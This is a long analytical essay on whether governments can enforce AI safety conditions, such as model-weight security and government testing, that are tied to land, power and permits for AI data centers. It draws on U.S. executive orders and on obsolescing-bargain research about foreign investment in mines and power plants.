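# The obsolescing bargain and safety conditions on land, power and chips for AI data centers

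## What governments grant to AI data centers and what they have asked in return

Companies that train and run large AI models need substantial amounts of land, electricity and specialized chips. Governments can often grant or withhold these, because public agencies lease land, issue permits, approve grid connections and license chip exports. Some officials and researchers want to attach conditions to these benefits. A company that receives a site or a fast permit would have to guard its AI models against theft, let government staff test them, or report on how they behave. Doubt about such deals comes from the study of foreign investment, where scholars call a deal an obsolescing bargain when its terms stop reflecting the parties' relative power after one of them has committed something it cannot take back.

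In a hypothetical case, a company that trains AI models wants to build a data center on a federal reservation near a high-voltage line. To win the lease, it promises that a government institute may test every model it trains there. The agency leases the land and speeds up the permits, and two years later the data center is running. The company then delays the testers' access, offers them only models it has already released, and eventually stops answering. The agency can no longer withhold the permits. It could sue or try to end the lease, but ending the lease would shut a facility the government was eager to have. The agency's leverage depends on what the company still needs from it, which differs for each part of a data center.

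### What a data center consists of

A large AI data center has a site, a power supply, a building and chips. The site is valuable mostly for what is nearby, especially high-voltage transmission lines and fiber-optic cable. The power comes from the grid, a plant beside the building (called "behind the meter"), or both. The building holds the cooling, backup systems and network. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the calculations for training and running a model.

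Computing hardware takes the largest share of the money. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, worked through the costs in early 2025 in the last part of its series *Compute in America*. It put the capital cost of a data center built around Nvidia's H100 chip at about $45,000 per GPU. Spread over four years, that is $11,250 a year. For electricity it assumed a 700-watt chip running at 80% of its peak, a further 25% for overheads such as cooling, and a price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour:

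0.7 kW × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 ≈ $552 a year

Power therefore costs about 5% as much as the capital. For a cluster of 100,000 such chips, the same figures give $4.5 billion of capital and $55 million a year of electricity. A month at a standstill would waste roughly $94 million of capital and save less than $5 million of power. Losing electricity therefore costs a data center far more than buying it. These are early-2025 prices for a chip that Nvidia had already superseded, and the figures have changed since, but the gap between the two costs is wide enough that the conclusion would hold despite a large error in either.

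The parts also take different lengths of time to build and wear out at different speeds. IFP put the useful life of AI chips at around four years, with better ones arriving every year. A gas-fired plant takes at least three years to build. IFP estimated that it takes closer to 20 years to pay for itself, though studies IFP cited found 9 to 17. Turbines were already scarce, and GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. A new transmission line takes ten years on average. The federal leasing program of January 2025 allowed two years from the start of construction to full operation for the data center itself.

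An owner who builds a gas plant next to a data center will replace the chips several times before the plant has paid for itself. IFP pointed out that each time, the owner can refill the old building or put the new chips somewhere with better power. By then the plant is a sunk investment, meaning the owner cannot recover the money by leaving or by using the plant for something else. The chips are less tied to the site because the owner can truck them to another building.

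Government benefits also differ in whether the developer still depends on them after construction. A construction permit is a one-off grant, because once the building stands, the developer needs nothing more from the office that issued it. But the developer must keep obtaining electricity and replacement chips. A government that controls their supply may hold a continuing lever, meaning something the developer still needs or can still lose after the data center is running.

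### Who makes the promise

In the invented case one company did everything, but in practice the work is often split among three: a developer that trains the AI models, an operator that runs the building, and a lessee that signs the lease for the land. OpenAI, for example, is a developer, but it and the investment group SoftBank announced $500 billion of data centers in January 2025 through a new company, Stargate. Cloud firms such as Oracle and CoreWeave build data centers and rent the computing power to others.

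The division matters because a contract ordinarily binds only those who sign it. Suppose a property company leases federal land and promises that every model trained there will undergo government testing. A developer that later rents space there is not bound by that promise unless its own rental contract repeats it. The government can pursue the property company, which probably has neither a copy of the model nor the right to hand one over. A flow-down clause, which requires a lessee to bind its tenants and contractors to the same duties, would formally extend the promise to the developer. Conversely, a developer may sign a promise to keep its models secure while another company controls the doors, guards and network on which that security depends.

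The promises at issue are safety obligations, which are duties to protect, test, report on or restrict AI models that a developer accepts as a condition of a public benefit. One is to secure model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Another is to allow government evaluation, in which testers probe a model for dangerous abilities such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A third is incident reporting, which means promptly telling an agency when someone steals weights or a model causes serious harm.

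Some of these duties are easier to check than others. An inspector can look at locks, access logs and staff clearances at the site. Evaluation needs the developer's continued help, because testers must have the current version of the model and enough access to find out what it can do. A reluctant developer can also hinder evaluation more easily than the other duties, by giving too little help without openly refusing.

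### Executive Order 14141

The White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), or Executive Order 14141, was the fullest American attempt at such a bargain. President Biden signed it on January 14, 2025, in the last week of his administration. It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find, if possible, at least three federal sites for "frontier AI data centers", meaning those that could be used to develop a model that roughly matches or beats the state of the art. The departments were to invite bids by the end of March 2025 and announce winners by the end of June. The winners would aim to start building by January 1, 2026 and run at full capacity by the end of 2027. Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) called the timetable ambitious and noted that the order did nothing to speed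 up the many state and local permits that transmission lines would probably need.

Lessees would pay the government fair market value for the land and cover all other costs, from environmental reviews and transmission lines to eventual decommissioning. In return, they would get a suitable site, faster federal permits and help with the grid connection. They would receive most of these benefits before the data center opened, while their duties would matter mainly afterwards.

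Section 4(h) listed ten things the lease or contract terms had to accomplish. Four concern AI models and the people with a stake in them.

The first of the four, security, required lessees to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These covered all property developed, used or stored at the site, including model weights. The Commerce Department would choose the standards through the AI Safety Institute, a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for testing advanced models. The institute was also to write new security guidelines for training and running frontier models. Section 4(h) did not specify whether lessees who signed in 2025 would have to follow those later guidelines or the 2025 standards.

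The order also required companies that owned or operated the data centers to sign a memorandum of understanding with the institute "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models at the site, with the aim of assessing national-security and other significant risks. Memoranda of understanding are often not enforceable as contracts, and the order named no test result that would oblige a developer to delay or change a model. A developer could satisfy the term by signing, and how well it cooperated after that would depend on what the memorandum contained.

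The order also required reports on the financing of the site and of the models running there, and the two departments could limit any investor's involvement on national-security grounds. Owners and operators had to take part in regular assessments of their models' national-security implications. They also had to commit to giving the government access to the models for national-security uses, on terms no worse than market rates. That commitment made the government a customer as well as an overseer, and an agency that relies on a company's models for intelligence work has one more reason to avoid a dispute with the company.

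Section 4(h) did not mention incident reporting, although the security standards might have required it. Most of the other terms were unrelated to safety. Lessees had to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour with new clean power, plan to offer spare computing capacity to startups, and buy, or prepare to buy, American-made chips. A lessee might therefore break the evaluation requirement but meet all the others, and an agency considering ending the lease would have to weigh that breach against the lessee's compliance elsewhere.

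The order expressly allowed a data center's owner and operator to be different companies, but it dealt less fully with developers that only rented computing power there. It placed most of the duties on "non-Federal parties", defined as private entities that contract with the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy. The evaluation memorandum was to cover any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", yet only owners and operators had to sign it. A developer that merely rented computing power would have signed neither a contract with a department nor the memorandum, and nothing in section 4(h) required the signatories to pass the duty on. The order left the departments to decide whether to write flow-down clauses into the leases.

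The executive order included almost nothing on breaches of the lease terms, although the White House's announcement, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), presented those terms as a way to "hold AI developers accountable". Section 4(h) set no fines, gave no inspection rights and did not specify when an agency could end a lease. Penalties appear only in section 4(i), which told the Secretary of Defense to issue rules within a year on protecting computing hardware at the department's sites, with "appropriate penalties consistent with applicable authorities". Those rules did not cover a refusal to let the institute test a model. Agencies normally put default and termination terms into the leases they draft, and an executive order is an instruction to them, not a contract, so the omissions mean less than they seem to. Still, the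 order gave agencies no guidance on which breaches were serious. It also created no right that an outsider could enforce against the government, so a rival company or a worried neighbor could not have used it to make an agency act.

### The proposal for Special Compute Zones

IFP thought the order was a good idea badly carried out, because it lacked a real plan to speed up permits, excluded natural gas by requiring clean power, and set security requirements too weak to stop the theft of important American technology. IFP instead proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions on federal land and elsewhere where the government would help companies build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, each using as much power as several nuclear plants produce. The government would speed up permits and help finance new kinds of power plant. In return, the companies would invest in enough security to withstand the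 most capable state-backed hackers.

The argument for tying faster energy access to security is that a developer that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not may fall behind, even though the theft of a powerful model would harm the whole country. Faster access to energy is, in IFP's view, the most valuable thing the government can offer these companies, so offering it in return for good security can make that security commercially worthwhile. This is a sound explanation of why a company would accept the condition, but a weaker one of why it would keep to it after the permits are in hand and the plant has its financing, when the competitive pressure remains.

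Two details of the proposal bear on that weakness. IFP wanted to bind "the builders, operators, and users" of the data centers, which would have included a developer that only rents one. It also cited the subsidies in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act as a precedent for attaching security terms to federal money. The Commerce Department can take back those subsidies from recipients who break their conditions, but IFP did not work out a comparable penalty for the zones.

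### The order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 after six months, on July 23, 2025, with a new order titled *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. His administration published its AI Action Plan the same day, which the law firm Wiley summarized in *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders* (2025). The new order kept the offer of federal land and faster permits and added possible loans, grants and tax incentives for large projects. It dropped the evaluation memorandum and the terms on model weights without replacing them.

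No lease under Biden's order is publicly known, and one is very unlikely given the timing. The Department of Energy asked industry for information on 16 possible sites in April 2025, but it named the four it preferred only on July 24, the day after the order was revoked. The order therefore shows what one administration was willing to ask for, but not whether developers would have kept such promises or agencies would have enforced them. It also shows that a condition that exists only as a president's instruction to agencies can be revoked before anyone signs it. A signed lease would have been harder to undo. Agencies have since offered federal sites on terms they set themselves.

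### What Washington expects of developers in late 2026

The federal government has continued to test AI models, but without tying the testing to land. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still within NIST, and makes voluntary agreements with developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, those three companies have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the center access to models before release, and the center has completed more than 40 assessments. Developers have thus accepted a good part of what the 2025 memorandum would have required, but they received no federal site in exchange and so would not lose one if they stopped.

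The main statement of current policy is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unusual skill at hacking. The order directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the same section, none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had set the period at 90 days. The administration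 had postponed the signing after industry complained of overregulation.

Outsiders cannot say exactly what developers have agreed to. Companies at a White House meeting accepted the framework in August, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), but the administration kept the thresholds and the list of trusted partners private. The text was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on September 10, and when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (2026) set out what remained unknown on October 13. This makes enforcement harder to judge, because outsiders cannot tell a breach from an agreed exception.

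Two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a firmer proposal, a 269-page bipartisan discussion draft. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the draft would require transparency reports from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, along with independent verification, and would override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. Reporting and verification duties like these would apply to a developer regardless of where it trained its models or who owned the data center.

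The administration, meanwhile, showed how it could press a developer without a new law. On June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. By then OpenAI had begun releasing its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that after such a demonstration no request to a developer is really voluntary. The dates make it reasonable to infer that OpenAI acted out of fear, but this is still an inference. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export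 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. Both come from export law, and neither depends on where a model was trained or on any benefit the government had granted its developer.

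## The obsolescing bargain in foreign investment

In the hypothetical lease, the agency was strong before construction and weak afterwards, which is the reverse of what the original theory of the obsolescing bargain predicts. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, set out that theory in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book on multinational companies. In his account, the host government is weak before the company builds and strong afterwards.

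Vernon developed the idea for mines and oil fields, mostly in developing countries. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, reviewed Vernon's three best-known books on the subject and found the same conflict at the center of each. Multinationals seek profit worldwide and answer to their shareholders, while governments pursue many aims within one territory and answer to their citizens. Vernon considered both sides legitimate and expected them to clash. He used the obsolescing bargain to explain why the advantage shifts from one side to the other.

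### Vernon's argument

A company looking for copper or oil usually has several countries to choose from, and it has capital and skills that the host country lacks. In *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, Eden, Lenway and Schuler describe how the government offers generous terms to win the investment, and the company then builds a mine that it cannot move out of the government's reach. Over time the original deal looks worse to the government, especially if the mine is far more profitable than either side expected and the company sends the profits home. Meanwhile, local people learn the business, and local firms may become able to run the mine. The government then raises taxes, demands part ownership or takes the mine outright.

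*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) traces the idea of the obsolescing bargain to Charles Kindleberger, who suggested in 1969 that a host country's bargaining strength tends to grow with time. Vernon named the idea and applied it to natural resources.

The advantage moves because, once the company has built, part of its investment is usually sunk. A mining company can sell its trucks and drills, but it can't sell a shaft for use elsewhere. The amount at risk is what the company spent minus what it could get by selling its assets. Demanding better terms from a partner after the partner's investment is sunk is called hold-up. It works because the partner would lose more by leaving than by accepting the new terms.

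### One mine in numbers

Suppose, ignoring interest, that a copper mine costs $1 billion to build and has ten years of ore. It earns $350 million a year and costs $100 million a year to run, which leaves $250 million for the company and the government to divide. The company has money for only one mine, and another country with a similar deposit would let it keep $180 million a year. The host government can therefore charge at most $70 million a year in tax, and the two sides settle on $60 million. The company expects to collect $1.9 billion over the decade.

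Once the mine is running, the company could sell the equipment for $100 million. It will keep mining as long as it expects to make more than that, which works out to about $10 million a year. The government can now raise the tax from $60 million to just under $240 million a year before the company would do better to close. At that rate, the company would recover only a tenth of the $1 billion it invested. The rival country's offer no longer limits the tax, because the company has already spent the money it would have invested there.

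A company that expects this will not build under the original terms. It may go elsewhere, build a smaller mine, or insist on getting its money back quickly. If the government charged no tax at first, the company would recover its $1 billion in four years and have much less to lose from a tax increase in the fifth. Thomas and Worrall cite earlier economists who explained tax holidays in this way. The government also loses, because companies that don't believe its promises won't build some mines that would have benefited both sides.

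### A contract that no court enforces

The economists Thomas and Worrall modeled agreements between a company and a government when neither can take the other to court. In the model, each side keeps the agreement only while future dealings are worth more to it than cheating today. The relationship must have no known last year. In a last year, the government would have nothing further to gain from the company and would seize everything, so the company would not invest.

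Each year the company decides how much to invest. Luck and the size of the investment determine the output, and the government then chooses how much of it to keep. It can keep everything. In the basic version the equipment wears out within the year, so the output is all there is to seize. If the government does seize it, the company never invests again. For a government that cares only about the expected total, the condition for keeping the contract is:

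t + αV ≥ r

Here t is what the contract gives the government this year, and r is the whole of this year's output. V is the value of everything the government will receive from next year onwards if it keeps the contract. The discount factor α, between 0 and 1, is the worth of a payment next year relative to the same payment today. The government's share today plus its discounted future share must be at least as large as what it could seize today. The condition must hold after every possible outcome, and it is hardest to satisfy in a good year, when there is most to seize. The company continues to invest only if it expects its future profits to be at least zero.

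Thomas and Worrall worked through a case in which good and bad years are equally likely. A bad year produces nothing, while a good year produces four times the square root of the investment. The most profitable investment is then 1, which produces 4 in a good year and 2 on average. The most the government can receive without driving the company away is 2 in each good year, or 1 a year on average. Future payments of 1 a year are worth α/(1 − α) today, so in a good year the government keeps the contract if:

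2 + α/(1 − α) ≥ 4

This requires α to be at least 2/3. A government that values next year's money at half of this year's would choose 4 over 3. A government that expects to lose office soon may well discount the future that heavily, whatever the country's long-term interest.

The model also explains why the company starts small. A large investment produces a large output, which the government is tempted to seize, so the company has to match its investment to what it has promised the government. It can get more protection from the promise by delaying payment. A payment due in several years gives the government little reason to keep the contract today, but that reason grows stronger as the date approaches, and the company can then safely invest more. With α at 7/8, the formulas for this example give a first investment of about 0.26 of the most profitable level. It rises to 0.43 after one good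 year, 0.70 after a second and 1 after a third, while bad years leave it unchanged. The government receives nothing until investment is about to reach its highest level.

The company's expected future profits therefore shrink as the government's expected income grows, although neither side has broken a promise. Thomas and Worrall treat this shift as part of the contract from the beginning, whereas Vernon describes a government overturning the original terms. This makes evidence about individual deals harder to interpret, since a rising tax bill may be either hold-up or what both sides had planned.

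Some of the model's assumptions are easier to relax than others. If the government dislikes risk and wants income sooner, payments can begin earlier, and investment still grows as long as the government doesn't dislike risk too much. If the equipment lasts for years, the government can seize it too, and the company builds up its equipment gradually for the same reason.

The company's threat never to return is harder to defend. Carrying it out would cost the company future profits too, so after a seizure both sides would gain by making a new deal. Thomas and Worrall therefore tried a milder punishment, in which the government goes back to the terms of a new relationship. In a simpler example without randomness, the discount factor needed to sustain the most profitable investment rose from 0.5 to about 0.71, meaning the government had to be more patient. Investment still started low and grew.

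### What happened to foreign investors

The history of expropriation, in which a government takes over private property, fits Vernon's theory well until the late 1970s. Thomas and Worrall cite a count by the management scholar Stephen Kobrin, who found that 76 developing countries forced foreign owners to give up ownership of at least 1,535 firms between 1960 and 1976. The count included forced sales and renegotiations as well as outright seizures. By book value, these firms made up 4.4% of all foreign-owned firms in the countries concerned. Thomas and Worrall also cite an estimate that governments took nearly 20% of foreign assets without compensation between 1956 and 1972, but Cuba accounted for most of that. Revolutions and newly won independence caused some of the best-known seizures, which are therefore weak evidence about the economics of sunk investment. But Kobrin concluded that only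 a small minority of the countries had carried out mass seizures for ideological reasons.

The wave then stopped, and a 1988 source that Thomas and Worrall cite found no major expropriations after 1978. They suggested that a glut of raw materials had made mines less valuable to seize, and that governments had become keener to share the risk of losses with foreign companies. More stable politics may also have contributed. But a government can exploit a company's sunk investment without taking its property, for example by raising taxes, which counts of expropriations don't include. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982, when the platforms were already in place.

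Manufacturing was a harder test for the theory because factories tend to be smaller than mines and depend more on knowledge that the company can withhold. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. The sample came from large firms that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad, and it excluded oil and mining companies. Kobrin measured who had won the bargain by the parent company's share of ownership, using a statistical method that accounted for the share's upper limit of 100%.

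Bargaining power helped to explain ownership, but Kobrin found no built-in tendency for manufacturing bargains to obsolesce. Power could move to the government where the technology was mature and the factory had few links to production abroad. Where technology kept changing and companies spread production over many countries, the bargain obsolesced very slowly, and the company's power sometimes grew. A third of the subsidiaries in the study were in Mexico and Brazil, but allowing for this made little difference to the results. Ownership share is an imperfect measure of how well a company bargained because, as Kobrin acknowledged, a 60% share is a poor result for a company that wanted all of the subsidiary and a good one for a company that wanted two-thirds.

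Thomas and Worrall disputed the conclusion about manufacturing. In their model of manufacturing investment, the government's returns rise over time unless an unusually strong factor works against this. The two positions are less opposed than they appear, because Kobrin measured ownership, and a government can collect more from a factory each year without owning more of it. The model also assumes that the company contributes nothing new except further investment, whereas new technology was central to Kobrin's explanation.

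Vachani (1995), in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, followed British, other European and American manufacturers in India over the fifteen years after the country passed restrictive legislation. This made it possible to observe change over time, which a comparison between countries cannot do. The study tested nine possible influences on how much of their subsidiaries the companies kept. The bargain did obsolesce, and American companies kept less of their ownership than European ones. Some of what helped a company secure a large share at a given moment did little to help it keep that share. According to Eden and colleagues, larger investments and more advanced technology did help companies keep their share. The Indian government also gave companies benefits in return for reducing their stakes, so the loss of ownership overstates what they lost. The Indian case shows that manufacturing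 bargains can obsolesce when a government legislates for it, which is compatible with Kobrin's finding that they do not generally tend to do so.

In one well-known case, the advantage moved from the government to the companies. In 1979, Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe studied the Mexican government's negotiations with foreign car companies, and Eden and colleagues summarize their findings. The government was strongest before the companies entered, because it controlled access to a market they wanted. Once built, the factories were sunk investments, as Vernon's theory requires, but Mexican suppliers and dealers now depended on the companies and lobbied for them. The government had also come to depend on these local businesses, and it still wanted the technology that the companies had promised to bring.

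### Private power plants

Power plants resemble mines more closely because they are expensive and immobile and take years to pay for themselves. In the 1990s, many developing countries invited private companies to build plants and sell the electricity to a state utility under long contracts. The value of new deals reached almost $14 billion in 1998 and fell to $3 billion a year later, after the Asian financial crisis. A Stanford research program studied what happened to the plants.

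Few contracts survived unchanged. Woodhouse (2005), in *The Experience with Independent Power Projects in Developing Countries*, an interim report of the program, found that Mexico was the only country in the sample that enforced its contracts without revision. The Philippines renegotiated 29 of 35. Woodhouse argued that most of the changes were not cases of hold-up, which would make them weaker support for Vernon than they appear.

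The reason is how these contracts divided the risk. The utility typically had to pay for a plant's capacity, often in dollars, whether or not it needed the electricity. When the crisis came, local currencies fell and demand for power dropped, but the bills stayed the same or grew. Utilities could not pass the cost to customers without a political fight. When the copper price falls, the company that owns the mine takes the loss, so no one has to reopen a contract. Under a power contract, the government takes the same kind of loss and then asks to renegotiate, even if it did not intend to exploit the company.

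In Thailand, renegotiation even helped the investors. Their contracts had exposed them to a fall in the currency, and the government agreed to take on part of that risk. Investors continued to think well of both Thailand and the Philippines, but they were bitter about Argentina, where the government converted infrastructure contracts from dollars to pesos in 2002 as the peso collapsed. Woodhouse concluded that contract stability is a poor measure of how an investment turns out, and that it matters more whether a government treats investors reasonably when conditions change.

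Woodhouse (2006), in *IPP Study Case Selection and Project Outcomes*, rated the outcomes of 34 entries for investors and host countries. Outcomes for investors were positive in 22, mixed in 8 and negative in 4. Outcomes for host countries were positive in 14, mixed in 14 and negative in 6. If governments had regularly used their advantage after construction, investors would be expected to have done worse than hosts. But the ratings were the researchers' judgments and relied partly on interviews with investors. They also leave out individual plants in Argentina, where investors in all sectors filed almost thirty arbitration claims, and in Malaysia, where accounts of the renegotiations conflict. The share of investors who did well was therefore probably lower than in the 34 entries.

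Timing made a large difference in Poland. One plant opened in 2000 and collected several years of full payments before the government considered canceling the contracts. Another, Elcho, began commercial operation in January 2004, the same week the authorities announced the cancellation. Its main owner demanded at least $370 million in compensation. As in the mine example, a company is most exposed just after it finishes building. But the Polish government was also preparing to join the European Union, which required a competitive electricity market, so its motive was not simply to take more from the plants.

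The terms of infrastructure projects often change even without a foreign investor. The Global Infrastructure Hub, which the G20 set up, found that a third of the public-private projects in its sample had been renegotiated, and that the share reached 45% by the tenth year after the financing closed.

### What protects a company after it has built

A foreign company is best protected when it has something the government still wants. A manufacturer that keeps bringing in new technology gives the host government a reason to treat it well, because seizing the factory would secure only the current technology. According to Kobrin, Vernon himself argued that companies regain their early advantage when an industry's technology becomes more demanding or its efficient scale grows. Oil companies regained some bargaining power this way when drilling moved into deep water.

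Exports and international production work similarly. A factory that makes one component for a product assembled elsewhere is of little use to a government that seizes it, because the company controls the other components and the customers. Thomas and Worrall mention companies that divided an activity between countries to make seizure less useful, or chose technology that was hard to operate without outside help. Such precautions can be costly. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies had departed from the most efficient design to have something new to offer when a government pressed them.

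Repeat investment is the main protection in their model, as a Canadian project illustrates. Imperial Oil canceled its Cold Lake tar sands project in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy program. When the company resumed work, it planned to invest in six stages. An executive explained that the company wanted "to make sure the incentives are still there." At each stage, the government had to consider that it might lose the later ones. The protection weakens as the last stage approaches, unless the company has other projects to offer.

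Local and foreign allies can also raise the cost of a seizure. Chile nationalized the copper mines of two American companies in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad and obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, received nothing. Two companies are too few to prove the point, but both dealt with the same government and worked in the same industry, which makes other explanations for the difference less likely.

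Treaties and arbitration are meant to supply the enforcement that Thomas and Worrall's model leaves out. The United States helped to set up an international center for settling investment disputes, whose judgments are binding. Thomas and Worrall thought that it could not ultimately extract more compensation than the host was willing to pay. According to Eden, Vernon thought in his last book, published in 1998, that investment treaties promised little and that governments could easily breach them. Eden and colleagues were more optimistic, arguing that the growing number of trade and investment agreements gives companies protection and bargaining leverage. Argentina's experience supports parts of both positions. Arbitration did not stop the government from rewriting its contracts, but the claims gave investors leverage as the two sides slowly moved towards a settlement.

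Pressure from a company's home government has a weaker record. In 1962 the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to any country that seized American property and did not meet its obligations within six months. The United States applied it only once, in 1963, after Sri Lanka nationalized the petrol distribution facilities of three oil companies. Having already lost the aid, Sri Lanka had nothing more to lose and nationalized almost all the others. Washington gradually weakened the rule and had effectively abandoned it by 1973.

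### Bargaining that never stops

By the early 2000s, many scholars of international business thought the obsolescing bargain was out of date. Governments that had once screened foreign investors now competed to attract them, and case studies had found many companies that kept their bargaining power after they had built. Eden and colleagues thought the theory could survive without its focus on the terms of entry and its assumption that the company's position must decline afterward. They called the revised theory the political bargaining model.

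The model keeps three parts of Vernon's theory: each side's goals, its resources and the constraints on it. A company's technology strengthens it only as far as the government wants that technology and cannot get it elsewhere. The same applies to a government's market or minerals. Constraints determine how much of this strength either side can use. For example, a treaty may forbid a tax increase, or a company may be bound by a promise to another government. Earlier contracts also limit both sides in later negotiations.

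The government and the company may also have compatible goals. For example, a government that wants competitive industries and a company that wants skilled suppliers can both gain from the same policy. They bargain repeatedly over taxes, regulations and trade rules, often with the rest of the industry and outside groups involved. The obsolescing bargain is then a special case in which their goals conflict and the government grows stronger relative to the company after the company enters the country.

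This account fits the Mexican car factories and the renegotiated power contracts better than Vernon's does, but it does so by predicting less. It holds that the outcome favors the side with more actual bargaining power, which is difficult to measure before the outcome is known. Anyone who infers that power from the outcome can explain any outcome. Vernon predicted which way the advantage would move, so the evidence from manufacturing could count against his account.

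The broader model is most useful for identifying what might reopen a settled deal. In Canada, the three big American carmakers had long been accepted as insiders with privileged access to the market. The arrival of Asian manufacturers disturbed that bargain and started new negotiations, in which the established companies and the newcomers competed for favorable treatment. Vernon expected similar pressure even in rich countries that had welcomed investors, and in his 1998 book he imagined governments asking the companies already there, "What have you done for me lately?"

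## Who gains leverage once a data center is built

Skeptics of safety conditions on AI data centers expect a developer to gain bargaining power by building, the reverse of what Vernon predicted for mines. They reason that the developer needs land, permits and a grid connection most before construction, and that the government cannot easily take these back. Once the facility is built, they argue, the government comes to depend on it for revenue and computing capacity. If so, the developer would risk little by no longer honoring its safety obligations.

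Both predictions rest on sunk investment, Vernon's on the company's and the skeptics' on the government's. In most data center deals both sides have made investments they can't recover, so the outcome depends on which side would lose more if the deal broke down and which would be willing to break it.

### One-off grants and continuing levers

Federal land fits well with the claim that a developer needs the government most before construction. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is preparing a 10-gigawatt campus on a former uranium enrichment site in Piketon, Ohio. According to Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk*, the site came with power lines, water and a procedure that holds every permitting agency to one timetable. Four months after the groundbreaking in March 2026, crews were still clearing old buildings, and OpenAI, the expected tenant,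 had not signed. The company expects to open the first phase in 2028, after which fast permits for that phase will have no further value. But it is less than a tenth of the planned campus, and later phases may need their own permits.

The claim fits many state and local deals less well, because those governments are weak from the start. Many states compete for data centers in the hope of jobs, tax revenue and investment, as The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes. They are in a similar position to Vernon's host country before the mine was built. However, Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026), in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, see regions gaining leverage as developers compete for very large sites, grid access and permits. A government can therefore ask for the most where few other places have enough electricity.

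Whether that leverage lasts depends on what the developer still needs after opening. A construction permit is granted once, but a sales tax exemption on equipment can be a continuing source of leverage because the developer has to replace its chips every few years. More than 35 states offer such exemptions or similar benefits, according to The Daily Signal's *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech*, and Virginia projected that its own would cost about $1.94 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. At an illustrative sales tax rate of 6%, an exemption on $3 billion of replacement chips would save the developer $180 million.

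A continuing benefit gives a government leverage only if the government may withhold it for the breach in question. If a state has promised a 20-year sales tax exemption in return for investment and jobs, a developer's refusal to let testers examine its models gives the state no grounds to withdraw the exemption. The benefit may also be controlled by a different government from the one seeking access. A federal agency that wants to test models may control the land but have no say over the state's sales tax or the local utility's power contract.

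El Paso, Texas, tied a continuing benefit to a condition. The city rebates 80% of a data center's city property tax for 15 years in the first phase, but reduces the payments if the developer misses a target of 50 jobs, according to *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' review of ten agreements between local governments and data center developers. The developer continues to need the rebate, and the city saves money by reducing it.

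### Who depends on the finished data center

Closing a data center would waste money that others had spent to serve it. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) reports that Entergy Louisiana is building a 100-mile, $1.2 billion power line for Meta's 2-gigawatt campus, and that another company has proposed a $1.4 billion line for a campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin. For Piketon, Latitude Media put the utility's spending on new lines at $4.2 billion. These lines could serve other customers, but few need a gigawatt in those places. If a data center closed, the utility would still have to recover the cost of its lines, possibly from households.

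Jobs create less dependence than one might expect. Good Jobs First, an advocacy group that opposes data center tax breaks, says in Bloomberg Tax's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking* that the facilities create "very few jobs". The agreements also require few jobs, with a minimum of 15 employees per phase in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and 70 jobs across two phases in Warrenton, Missouri.

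The revenue from a data center also gives its developer leverage. Under the agreement with Warrenton, which had 8,429 residents in 2020, the developer will pay $45 million to the county sheriff's department over 15 years and $30 million to the emergency services board, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Closing the data center would cut the sheriff's budget. A federal agency that closed it would not bear this loss, but it would hear from the members of Congress who represent the county. The federal government also has its own reasons to keep a large data center open, especially if its intelligence agencies use the models that run there.

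Dependence can also shrink. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, temporarily stopped permits for new data centers, citing their effects on the environment and the economy. A month earlier, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, had approved a permanent ban on building them. These measures apply to new construction, so they do not show that officials would close a running data center, but an official who wanted to close an unpopular one would face less resistance.

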